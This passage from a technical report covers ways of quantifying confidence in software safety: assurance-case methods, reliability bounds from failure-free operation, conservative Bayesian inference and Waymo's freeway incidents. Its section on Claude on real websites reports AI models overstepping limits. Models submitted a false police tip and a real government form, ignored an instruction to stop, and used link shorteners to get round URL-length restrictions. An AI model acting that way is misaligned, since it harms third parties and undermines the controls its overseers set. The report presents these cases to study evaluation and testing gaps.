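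The work involved may also put assessors off. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that an argument with about 350 parts would take 14 hours to assess with one Bayesian method, 26 hours with one Dempster-Shafer method, and 13 hours with their own method, Certus. They assumed five minutes for each piece of evidence and did not time anyone. Five minutes is rarely enough to find out whether the number an assessor enters is justified.

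### Counterexamples from NASA

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve methods and finds cases where nine of them give implausible results.

In one Dempster-Shafer method, good evidence about some hazards can hide bad evidence about another. In an argument covering 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable. Belief that all the hazards were under control fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard. Belief fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

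In one Bayesian method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 89% to 86%. In another method, the assessment of a hazard list depends partly on whether there is information about the competence of the people who wrote it, so even records showing that they are incompetent would count in the list's favour.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors should calculate confidence only after establishing that the argument is sound. Strong evidence that a hazard is not under control would leave the top claim unsupported, so the assessor would never reach the calculation. In the example of the incomplete hazard list, their formula multiplies 90% confidence in the other subclaims by 0.1% confidence in the list, which gives about 0.09%, so even someone who skipped the logical check would see the problem. They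 call the examples that divide or merge hazards contrived, because real hazards usually have natural boundaries. Their weighted average is a better answer to those examples, because if the weights reflect each hazard's share of the risk, splitting one hazard into ten also splits its weight and leaves the total unchanged.

The logical check removes the extreme cases but not the milder ones. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that each of 19 hazards is under control and 80% confident about a twentieth, and accepts all twenty claims as true. With equal weights, the average confidence is about 94%. But the probability that all twenty hazards are under control cannot exceed 80%, the probability that the twentieth is. The average instead estimates the chance that the system handles whichever hazard arises.

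A reviewer can catch this mistake by asking whether the main claim could still be true if one of the subclaims were false. If it could not, confidence in the main claim cannot exceed confidence in the weakest subclaim. For the subclaims in the table, the limit is 0.80, which rules out the four highest results. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest keeping the older sum and product rules as an extra check, because one weak subclaim lowers both sharply.

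Graydon and Holloway also complained more broadly that almost nobody had tested whether these methods work. Only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment, one an experiment with 31 master's students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. Bloomfield and Rushby's report responds to the counterexamples with calculations but does not include a trial on real safety cases. Of the 19 practitioners in the interview study mentioned earlier, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

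### When a number is worth calculating

Numbers can make a vague judgement easier to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion as a reason to quantify, because officials had interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before it. But they cite the Challenger disaster as a warning, because NASA's managers relied on risk estimates that left out much of what they did not know.

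Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) prefer to avoid numbers in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence is consistent, has an uncontroversial interpretation, and comes from a trusted source and a sound method. Any other claim is uncertain, unless someone can reliably enforce it or detect when it stops being true, in which case it may be treated as an assumption. If any claim the argument needs is uncertain, the top claim is uncertain too, as with "unsupported" in Assurance 2.0. This avoids false precision but doesn't show how much doubt remains. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases either.

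Confidence figures are most useful for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to investigate next or whether a cheaper set of tests would weaken the argument much. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends them mainly for less critical systems, where a company may accept lower confidence to save effort. A developer who reports a figure should include the formula and the starting estimates, since the same three estimates can give 55% or 99.7% depending on the formula.

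Some calculations do need an absolute figure. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence that a system has no critical faults with the number of hours it has run without failure to predict how much longer it will run without a critical failure.

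## Estimating risk from failure-free operation

A record of failure-free operation is evidence that a system rarely violates a safety property, though it doesn't prove that the system never will. If the company has run thousands of the agent's scripts without losing a backup, scripts that delete backups are probably rare. The estimate of the remaining risk depends on how many scripts ran, how the company chose them, and what it had reason to believe beforehand.

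### The basic bound

Suppose each use fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean uses needed for 95% confidence:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability per use is below p takes about 3/p failure-free uses. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 uses, because a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or higher would complete that many without failing at most 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 failure-free uses, which support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

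This kind of confidence measures how demanding the test was, not the probability that the system is good enough. That probability also depends on what people knew before the test. A company that already had strong reasons to think its agent was dangerous should be less than 95% sure that the agent is good enough after 30,000 uses without a failure.

The bound also assumes that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use, and that someone notices every failure. A deleted backup, for example, may go unnoticed until somebody needs it, so a system could have failed during a year without complaints.

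The same formula works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of uses. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Critical aircraft systems are required to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

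They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance of another t hours without one is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million essentially has to believe before the test that the system is that reliable.

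Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could close the gap. A developer's good record helps a little. If all we know about a method is that it succeeded in all n of its past projects, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Repairing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In one command and control system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

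Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion that year. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from the bugs that testers had removed from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

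Systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of a million by Butler and Finelli's calculation. A flight control system gets ten or more inputs a second, so its testing cannot be shortened this way.

Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliability from its software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time never allowed an assumed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate protection. Similarly, a second set of backups that the agent cannot reach would probably protect the company better than another million test runs.

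### Conservative Bayesian inference

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor has a software protection system and a simpler hardware one. In the early 1990s, the software was required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

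According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the people involved seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when this reasoning is justified.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the evidence comes in. Few experts can honestly supply one. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them only for the few beliefs they can defend, then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. In the simplest case it has three steps:

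1. The expert states one belief, that the failure probability is at most y, and a doubt x that this is wrong.
2. The worst prior consistent with this puts probability 1 − x on a failure probability of exactly y, and probability x on a system that always fails.
3. The chance of failure on the next use is the average of the two, (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy.

This is the formula for overall risk from the previous section, with failure certain if the argument is wrong.

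To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, an expert who believes the failure probability is 1 in 10,000 must be at least 99.91% confident in that belief, leaving a doubt of no more than 0.0009. An expert who is 99% confident can claim only about 1 in 100, however small the failure probability they believe in, because the 1% doubt dominates the sum of the doubt and that probability.

Failure-free uses quickly lower the worst-case estimate of risk, because a system that always fails cannot produce even one. The worst case then becomes a system that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have run without failure so far. The table shows Bishop and colleagues' results for an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005.

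| Clean uses | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

The last column never falls below 0.0005, even after a million clean uses. The expert has said nothing about how likely smaller failure rates are, so the worst prior gives them no probability. This limit disappears if the expert also believes that the system may have no faults. With the other beliefs unchanged, 1,000 clean uses bring the worst case down to 0.00019 if the expert gives that a 50% chance, and to 0.00003 if the expert gives it a 90% chance.

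### The probability of perfection

*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) calls software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, however long it runs. If "fail" means "violate the safety property", the probability of perfection is the probability that the unproven property holds in that environment. In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 systems were safe, so the initial probability of perfection was 80%.

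Proofs and evidence about the development process enter the calculation here. An engineer may have proved the most important parts of a program correct, kept the design simple, and used a process whose earlier products have never failed. This is a reason to think the program may be completely correct, though it doesn't translate naturally into a failure rate such as 1 in 200,000.

A probability of perfection is also useful because it applies to any number of uses. To be 99% sure of 100 uses without a failure, the failure probability per use must be about 1 in 10,000. For 10,000 uses, it must be about 1 in a million. Someone who is 99% sure that the system is perfect is at least 99% sure that it will not fail, however many times it is used.

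Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine this prior with a clean record. Let s be the prior chance of perfection, and suppose that an imperfect system fails with probability q on each use. After n clean uses, the chance that the next m are also clean is

> [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The value of q is unknown, but Strigini and Povyakalo prove that some value gives the lowest result, and that spreading the probability over several failure rates cannot lower that result further.

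Suppose s, the probability that the system is perfect, is 90%, and the system has had 1,000 clean uses. If imperfect systems failed once in 100 uses, almost none would have survived that long, so this one would almost certainly be perfect. If they failed once in a million uses, they would probably survive the next 1,000 as well. The chance of surviving the next 1,000 uses is lowest for a failure rate in between, at about 7 failures in 10,000 uses. At that rate, out of 1,000 systems, 900 are perfect and about 49 of the 100 imperfect ones survive the first 1,000 uses. About 24 of those 49 survive the next 1,000. So 924 of the 949 systems that survive the first 1,000 uses also survive the next 1,000, or about 97.4%. Whatever the failure rate of imperfect systems, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 uses is at least this high.

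The next table gives the same guarantee for other priors and periods, always after 1,000 clean uses.

| Prior chance of perfection | Next 100 uses | Next 1,000 | Next 10,000 | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

The prior must reflect any failed proof attempt. In the earlier example, a missing proof left a 78% chance of safety if safe systems seldom get proofs, and a 29% chance if they usually do. After 1,000 failure-free uses, the lower bound on the probability of no failures in the next 1,000 would be about 94% in the first case and 70% in the second.

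Failure-free uses are much weaker evidence that the property itself is true. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an expert initially gives a system a 90% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of having a failure probability above 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, 1,000 failure-free uses raise the chance of perfection only to 90.6%, and an infinite number would raise it to 90.9%, because a system with a minute failure rate produces the same record as a perfect one. A company can therefore become confident that its backups will survive the next year but remain almost as unsure as before whether the property holds.

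Confidence about the near future may be enough to begin operating a system. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that aircraft software certification actually works this way. A new type of aircraft may make 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet may eventually make more than 100 million. The tests cannot support a prediction over that many flights, but they can support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether it is plausible.

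An assumption that sounds pessimistic can make these calculations too optimistic. Suppose an assessor assumes that an imperfect system fails on every use. Before testing, this is the most pessimistic assumption possible, but under that assumption a single failure-free use implies that the system is perfect. The worst prior depends on the claim and the evidence, so an assessor has to find it again when either changes.

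### Self-driving cars

In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used the basic bound to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, a developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver and, before any road testing, has some confidence of success. This confidence might come from simulations, or from a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

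| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Basic bound | 275 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

The second row requires fewer miles because the prior already supplies most of the confidence. A developer who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as one. The 69 million miles only raise that figure to 95%. A regulator should therefore examine the evidence behind the prior at least as carefully as the mileage.

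With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues' formula raises the requirement in the second row from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under what is now the worst prior, a car that met the goal would be almost incapable of a fatal accident, so the accident is strong evidence that this car did not meet it. A developer who could rule out such extreme safety in advance would need fewer miles.

### Tests that pass or fail together

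All these calculations assume that uses are independent. Tests of the script that deletes the backups only on 29 February, one day in 1,461, can violate this assumption. If a tester picks one day at random and runs the script 30,000 times that day, the runs all share the same date, so they all pass or all fail. The chance that they all pass is 1,460 in 1,461 however many times the tester runs the script, so 30,000 runs provide no more evidence than one.

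Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows an assessor to be unsure whether tests are independent. Its model has one parameter for the probability of failure and another for the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the second is 1, every test has the same outcome as the one before. A system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 then has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing every test, however many are run.

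In the main example, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, so that successes tend to occur together. Tests without failures at first raise the worst-case confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, but as more tests pass, that confidence peaks and then falls towards zero. A system with any failure rate above zero would eventually fail if the tests were independent, so the longer the record without failures, the harder it is to explain by independent tests of such a system. Correlation explains a million successes as well as it explains ten. For example, the tests may all have been easy, or the program that checks the results may be missing the failures.

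It would be odd to trust a system less because it keeps working. This result arises partly because the prior gives no probability to the system being perfect, although a perfect system would also produce an endless record without failures. In preliminary results, Salako and Zhao found that allowing for the possibility that the system has no faults brings the cautious answer much closer to the ordinary one.

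Their result is still a good reason to spend some of the testing budget on making tests independent. The company could run scripts on different dates, machines and disks, and reset the machine between runs. It could also delete a few test backups deliberately to check whether its monitoring detects the deletions. Negative correlation, in which failures tend to be followed by successes, made no noticeable difference in Salako and Zhao's examples.

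### When the record includes a failure

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for predicting failure-free operation. An expert divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and says how likely each range is. The operating record may include failures. The method then finds the lowest probability, consistent with the expert's beliefs, that the next m uses will all be failure-free.

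An ordinary Bayesian calculation, used here for comparison, starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The conservative expert assigns each of three ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the same total probability as that calculation does, but does not say how the probability is distributed within each range. The target is a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 uses.

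| Failures so far | Total uses needed, ordinary prior | Total uses needed, conservative prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the conservative expert needs ten times as many uses as an expert with an ordinary prior. The ordinary prior is consistent with everything the conservative expert has said, so the whole difference comes from details that only the ordinary prior specifies. A reviewer who sees a smooth prior in a safety case should ask whether anyone has evidence for its shape.

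If an expert has stated only a chance that the system is perfect, a failure reduces the guarantee to zero, however many uses were failure-free. The failure shows that the system is imperfect, and the expert has set no limit on how bad an imperfect system could be. To avoid this, the expert must also state beforehand how likely different failure rates are if the system has faults.

After a failure, developers usually repair the fault and would like to restart the count from zero. In 1997, Littlewood and another colleague, David Wright, showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In the table's ordinary calculation, the developer would then need 9,229 uses in total. Restarting the count would require only 4,602 new uses, even if the repair had introduced another fault.

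### Where the prior comes from

The strongest objection to these methods is that their results depend heavily on the prior, which may be little more than a guess. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that experts are poor at estimating software failure rates. People learn to judge probabilities when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. A software expert sees few comparable products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

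They reply that experts have to judge only how likely the system is to be free of dangerous faults, and that evidence can support this judgment. The same developers may have made a series of similar products with no known faults. Past projects may also show what share of faults a verification method catches, and how many faults there usually are before it is applied. But a product that has run for years without trouble may still contain a fault, so even the past successes may not have been fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such products as having a failure rate close to zero instead of exactly zero.

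Rushby and colleagues propose checking the numbers by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a particular kind of mistake, then counting how many approved systems have never failed in service. They admit that both approaches have weaknesses.

Conservative inference therefore protects an assessor from unstated assumptions, but it cannot correct a stated belief that is wrong. In the last table on perfection, if the prior should have been 50% instead of 90%, the guarantee for the next 1,000 uses falls from 97.4% to 82.8%. A developer can report the result for several priors, so that a reviewer who disagrees with one can look up another.

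The company with the script-writing agent can defend a high prior much more easily for its checker than for the agent. The checker is simple enough to verify, so a 90% chance that it never approves a script containing the deletion command may well be too low. There is no comparable reason to think that the agent will never write a script that destroys the backups some other way.

### When the system changes

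A record of failure-free operation is direct evidence only about the version of the system that produced it. A developer who changes the system can discard the record, which wastes evidence, or count all of it towards the new version, which assumes that the change did not make failure more likely.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how many miles a new version of a self-driving car must drive, given the old version's record and the developer's confidence that the new version is at least as safe. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed. If the developer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If the developer is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city, where the operational profile is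 different.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the calculation for the old version started from 90% confidence that it had met its safety goal, whereas the calculation for the new one starts only from the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. A developer with direct evidence for the new version, such as a fresh verification of its safety system, could start from that evidence instead.

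Software companies may update an AI agent's underlying model several times a year, so the company should record which version wrote each script. If 30,000 clean uses are spread over six versions, the current version may have only 5,000 of them. The basic bound for that version alone is then about 6 failures in 10,000 uses instead of 1. To claim a lower failure rate, the company needs a reason to believe that each update left the agent at least as safe as before.

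## When the inputs cannot be known in advance

In an open-ended deployment, nobody can list or bound the inputs, tasks or length of operation in advance. Examples include an agent that takes any request from any employee and a car that may meet anything on the road. The methods described so far still apply, but each relies on an assumption about future use that may turn out to be false.

| Treatment | What it assumes about future use | How the assumption can fail |
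|---|---|---|
| Proof | The environment behaves as the model describes | The company installs another program that deletes backups |
| Safety case | The list of hazards is complete | A task involves a danger that nobody listed |
| Estimate from past operation | Inputs arrive with the same probabilities as before | A new department starts using the agent for different work |

A proof that approved scripts leave the backups alone no longer applies to the machine after the company installs the new program, even if the proof contains no mistakes.

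### City miles and freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has an unusually long safety record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to company figures reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

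On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two incidents behind the order. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

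The safety record and the ban are compatible. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only city streets. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and that month its co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Anyone who used the city record as evidence about freeways assumed that the operational profile had not changed, and that assumption was wrong.

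The record also leaves out the Route 101 incidents that worried the DMV. Waymo says they caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. But a car that enters a closed lane where people are working has violated a safety property even if it hits nobody. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised aggregate safety figures for giving too little weight to unusual cases like these.

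Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 vehicles, and resumed freeway rides in July after a software update. According to the recall filing, the cars had given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The November incidents therefore also refuted a second assumption, that the update had solved the problem.

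Before it lifts its ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways, the California DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Driving more miles in the city would not provide that evidence.

### When a rare input becomes common

Testers normally try to give each class of input the same share of tests as it has in real use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates what the tests can still show if the shares differ. The main application is nuclear protection systems, where each class is a type of plant incident.

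Suppose testers run nᵢ tests of class i, none of which fails, and class i makes up a share pᵢ of real use. If inputs of class i fail with probability qᵢ, the probability of failure on demand is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … The chance that all the tests pass is at most

> e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …)

A bound with 95% confidence has to allow for all failure probabilities that would let the tests pass at least 5% of the time. For these, n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … is at most ln 20, or about 3. In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use, which gives

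> probability of failure on demand ≤ 3 × (the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ)

If the shares match, every pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the result is the basic bound of 3/N.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests in five classes, the rarest of which has six tests. If that class makes up 0.2% of real use, as it does in the tests, the bound is about 0.1%. If its share of real use grows to 10.2%, the bound becomes 3 × 0.102/6, or about 5%, which is 51 times as high. (An exact calculation gives 4%.) The 3,000 tests then give the same bound as about 59 tests whose class shares match real use.

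Preparing for such a change takes relatively few tests. Adding 300 tests of the rarest class keeps the bound below about 2.3 in 1,000 even if any one class grows by 10 percentage points. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes keeps it at 1 in 1,000.

If a class of inputs has no tests, the worst case is that every input in it fails. For example, a company that expects 5% of its agent's tasks to involve databases, and has never tested the agent on such tasks, cannot use its tests to claim a failure probability below 5%.

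The method still assumes someone has listed all the classes and can say how much each might grow. It also assumes the tested inputs in a class are typical of that class. A car might handle every construction zone in its daytime tests and still fail at night, so construction zones by day and by night may have to be separate classes.

### Carrying a record over to new conditions

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this wastes useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. In their method, the assessor states how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Conservative Bayesian inference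 then finds the worst result consistent with that belief and with both operating records. The earlier calculation for new versions of a self-driving car works this way.

The assessor needs a reason for the confidence, and a good one is that engineers have added an independent safety monitor that can stop the system. If the monitor never causes a failure itself, every input that makes the new system fail would also have made the old one fail, so the new system is at least as safe under any operational profile. The comparison holds only when both systems work in the same place, so the new system may be less safe on freeways than the old one was in the city.

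Stress testing is another possible reason. Suppose a nearly full disk makes the agent's work harder. The company sets up its tests so that half the tasks involve a nearly full disk, compared with 5% in real use. If the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 of these tasks and 1 in 100,000 of the others, the failure probabilities are:

> In the tests: 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.00001 ≈ 5 in 10,000
> In real use: 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.6 in 10,000

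The agent will therefore fail less often in real use than in the tests. But if the engineers have misjudged which tasks are hard, and the two failure rates are reversed, it will fail almost twice as often in real use as in the tests.

Salako and colleagues also warn that beliefs which sound alike can support very different conclusions. For example, an assessor might think there is an 80% chance that the old version of a system is mediocre, in which case the new version is certainly no worse. If the old version is instead excellent, the assessor gives the new one an even chance of matching it. Overall, the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse. A long record without failures then makes it almost certain that the old version is excellent, which lowers that confidence to about 50%. An assessor who claims 90% confidence should therefore say whether it would still apply if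 the old version turned out to be excellent.

These calculations can show how much a belief about the change adds to confidence in safety, but the belief has to be justified separately. Waymo's city record would have helped show that its cars were safe on freeways only if someone had good reason to think that freeways were no harder for them.

### Kinds of input that nobody has seen

Bishop and Povyakalo's bound needs a complete list of classes, but in an open-ended deployment some tasks will not belong to any class on the list. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, shows how often to expect this. If N tasks have arrived so far, and N₁ kinds of task have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next task is of a kind never seen before is about

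> N₁ / N

If 4,000 kinds of task have each appeared exactly once in 1,000,000 tasks, about 0.4% of future tasks will be of a kind not seen before. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day will get about 40 of these a day.

This works because a task removed at random from the record is in the same position as a new task that arrives after the other N − 1. The rest of the record contains no task of the same kind exactly when that kind appeared once, which has probability N₁/N. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the average value of N₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all kinds. This equals the chance that a task is of a kind that did not appear among N − 1 earlier tasks.

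The estimate measures only how often new kinds of task arrive, but the record also contains some evidence of how dangerous they are. If the agent handled all 4,000 of the one-off tasks without a failure, the basic bound limits its chance of failing on a new kind to roughly 3 in 4,000. Multiplying this by the estimated rate of 0.4% gives 3 in a million, the same as the basic bound for a million tasks without a failure.

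Splitting the bound this way is useful when the profile changes. If 20% of the agent's tasks for a new department are of new kinds, up from 0.4% in its earlier work, the bound for the department's tasks rises from 3 in a million to 150 in a million. This assumes that the new department's unfamiliar tasks are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that tasks arrive independently and that their probabilities stay the same. The estimate also depends on how tasks are divided into kinds. If copying sales files and copying payroll files are separate kinds, more kinds will have appeared only once. If every task is its own kind, the estimated chance that the next task will be of a new kind is 100%. Engineers should therefore define the kinds before counting, based on differences that could affect safety.

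### Searching for unknown hazards

The car industry standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to recognise a person carrying a large mirror. The standard calls its subject "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the car handles them | Change the design or restrict where the car drives |
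| Unknown | No action needed | Search for them |

Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. Once they find one, they can address it. ISO 21448 requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that they have found every hazard.

Engineers cannot count the scenarios they have not found, but they can track how often their search still turns up new ones. This rate is informative only if the search covers conditions similar to those of later use. For example, test drives in Phoenix will find few problems with snow, however long they continue.

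The approach also assumes that engineers can fix what they find. By November 2026, construction closures had been a known hazard for Waymo's cars for at least six months. The cars still drove into one, because the fix did not work well enough. A longer search for unknown scenarios would not have prevented this.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and on 18 July the model submitted a made-up tip to the police through a form on the site. The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators.

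According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". This list was wrongly assumed to cover every harmful action. Because the pages were random, nobody could have checked the list against them beforehand.

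Other cases in Anthropic's report involved false assumptions about the environment. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a research model that was supposed to work on a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page.

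*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses in some of Claude's tools to block unwanted actions, and several models got around the limit with free link-shortening services. A restriction may stop nearly every unwanted action that occurs by chance and still fail against a system that keeps trying other ways around it.

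The false tip also shows why estimates from past operation depend on detecting failures reliably. Anthropic found it on 28 September while reviewing evaluation transcripts, more than two months after the model submitted it. Anyone making an estimate in August would have counted that run as free of failures.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company has also stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline. Offline tests are safer and run in a known environment, but they resemble real use less, so they are weaker evidence about what Claude will do on live websites.

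### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world, and gives three reasons for it.

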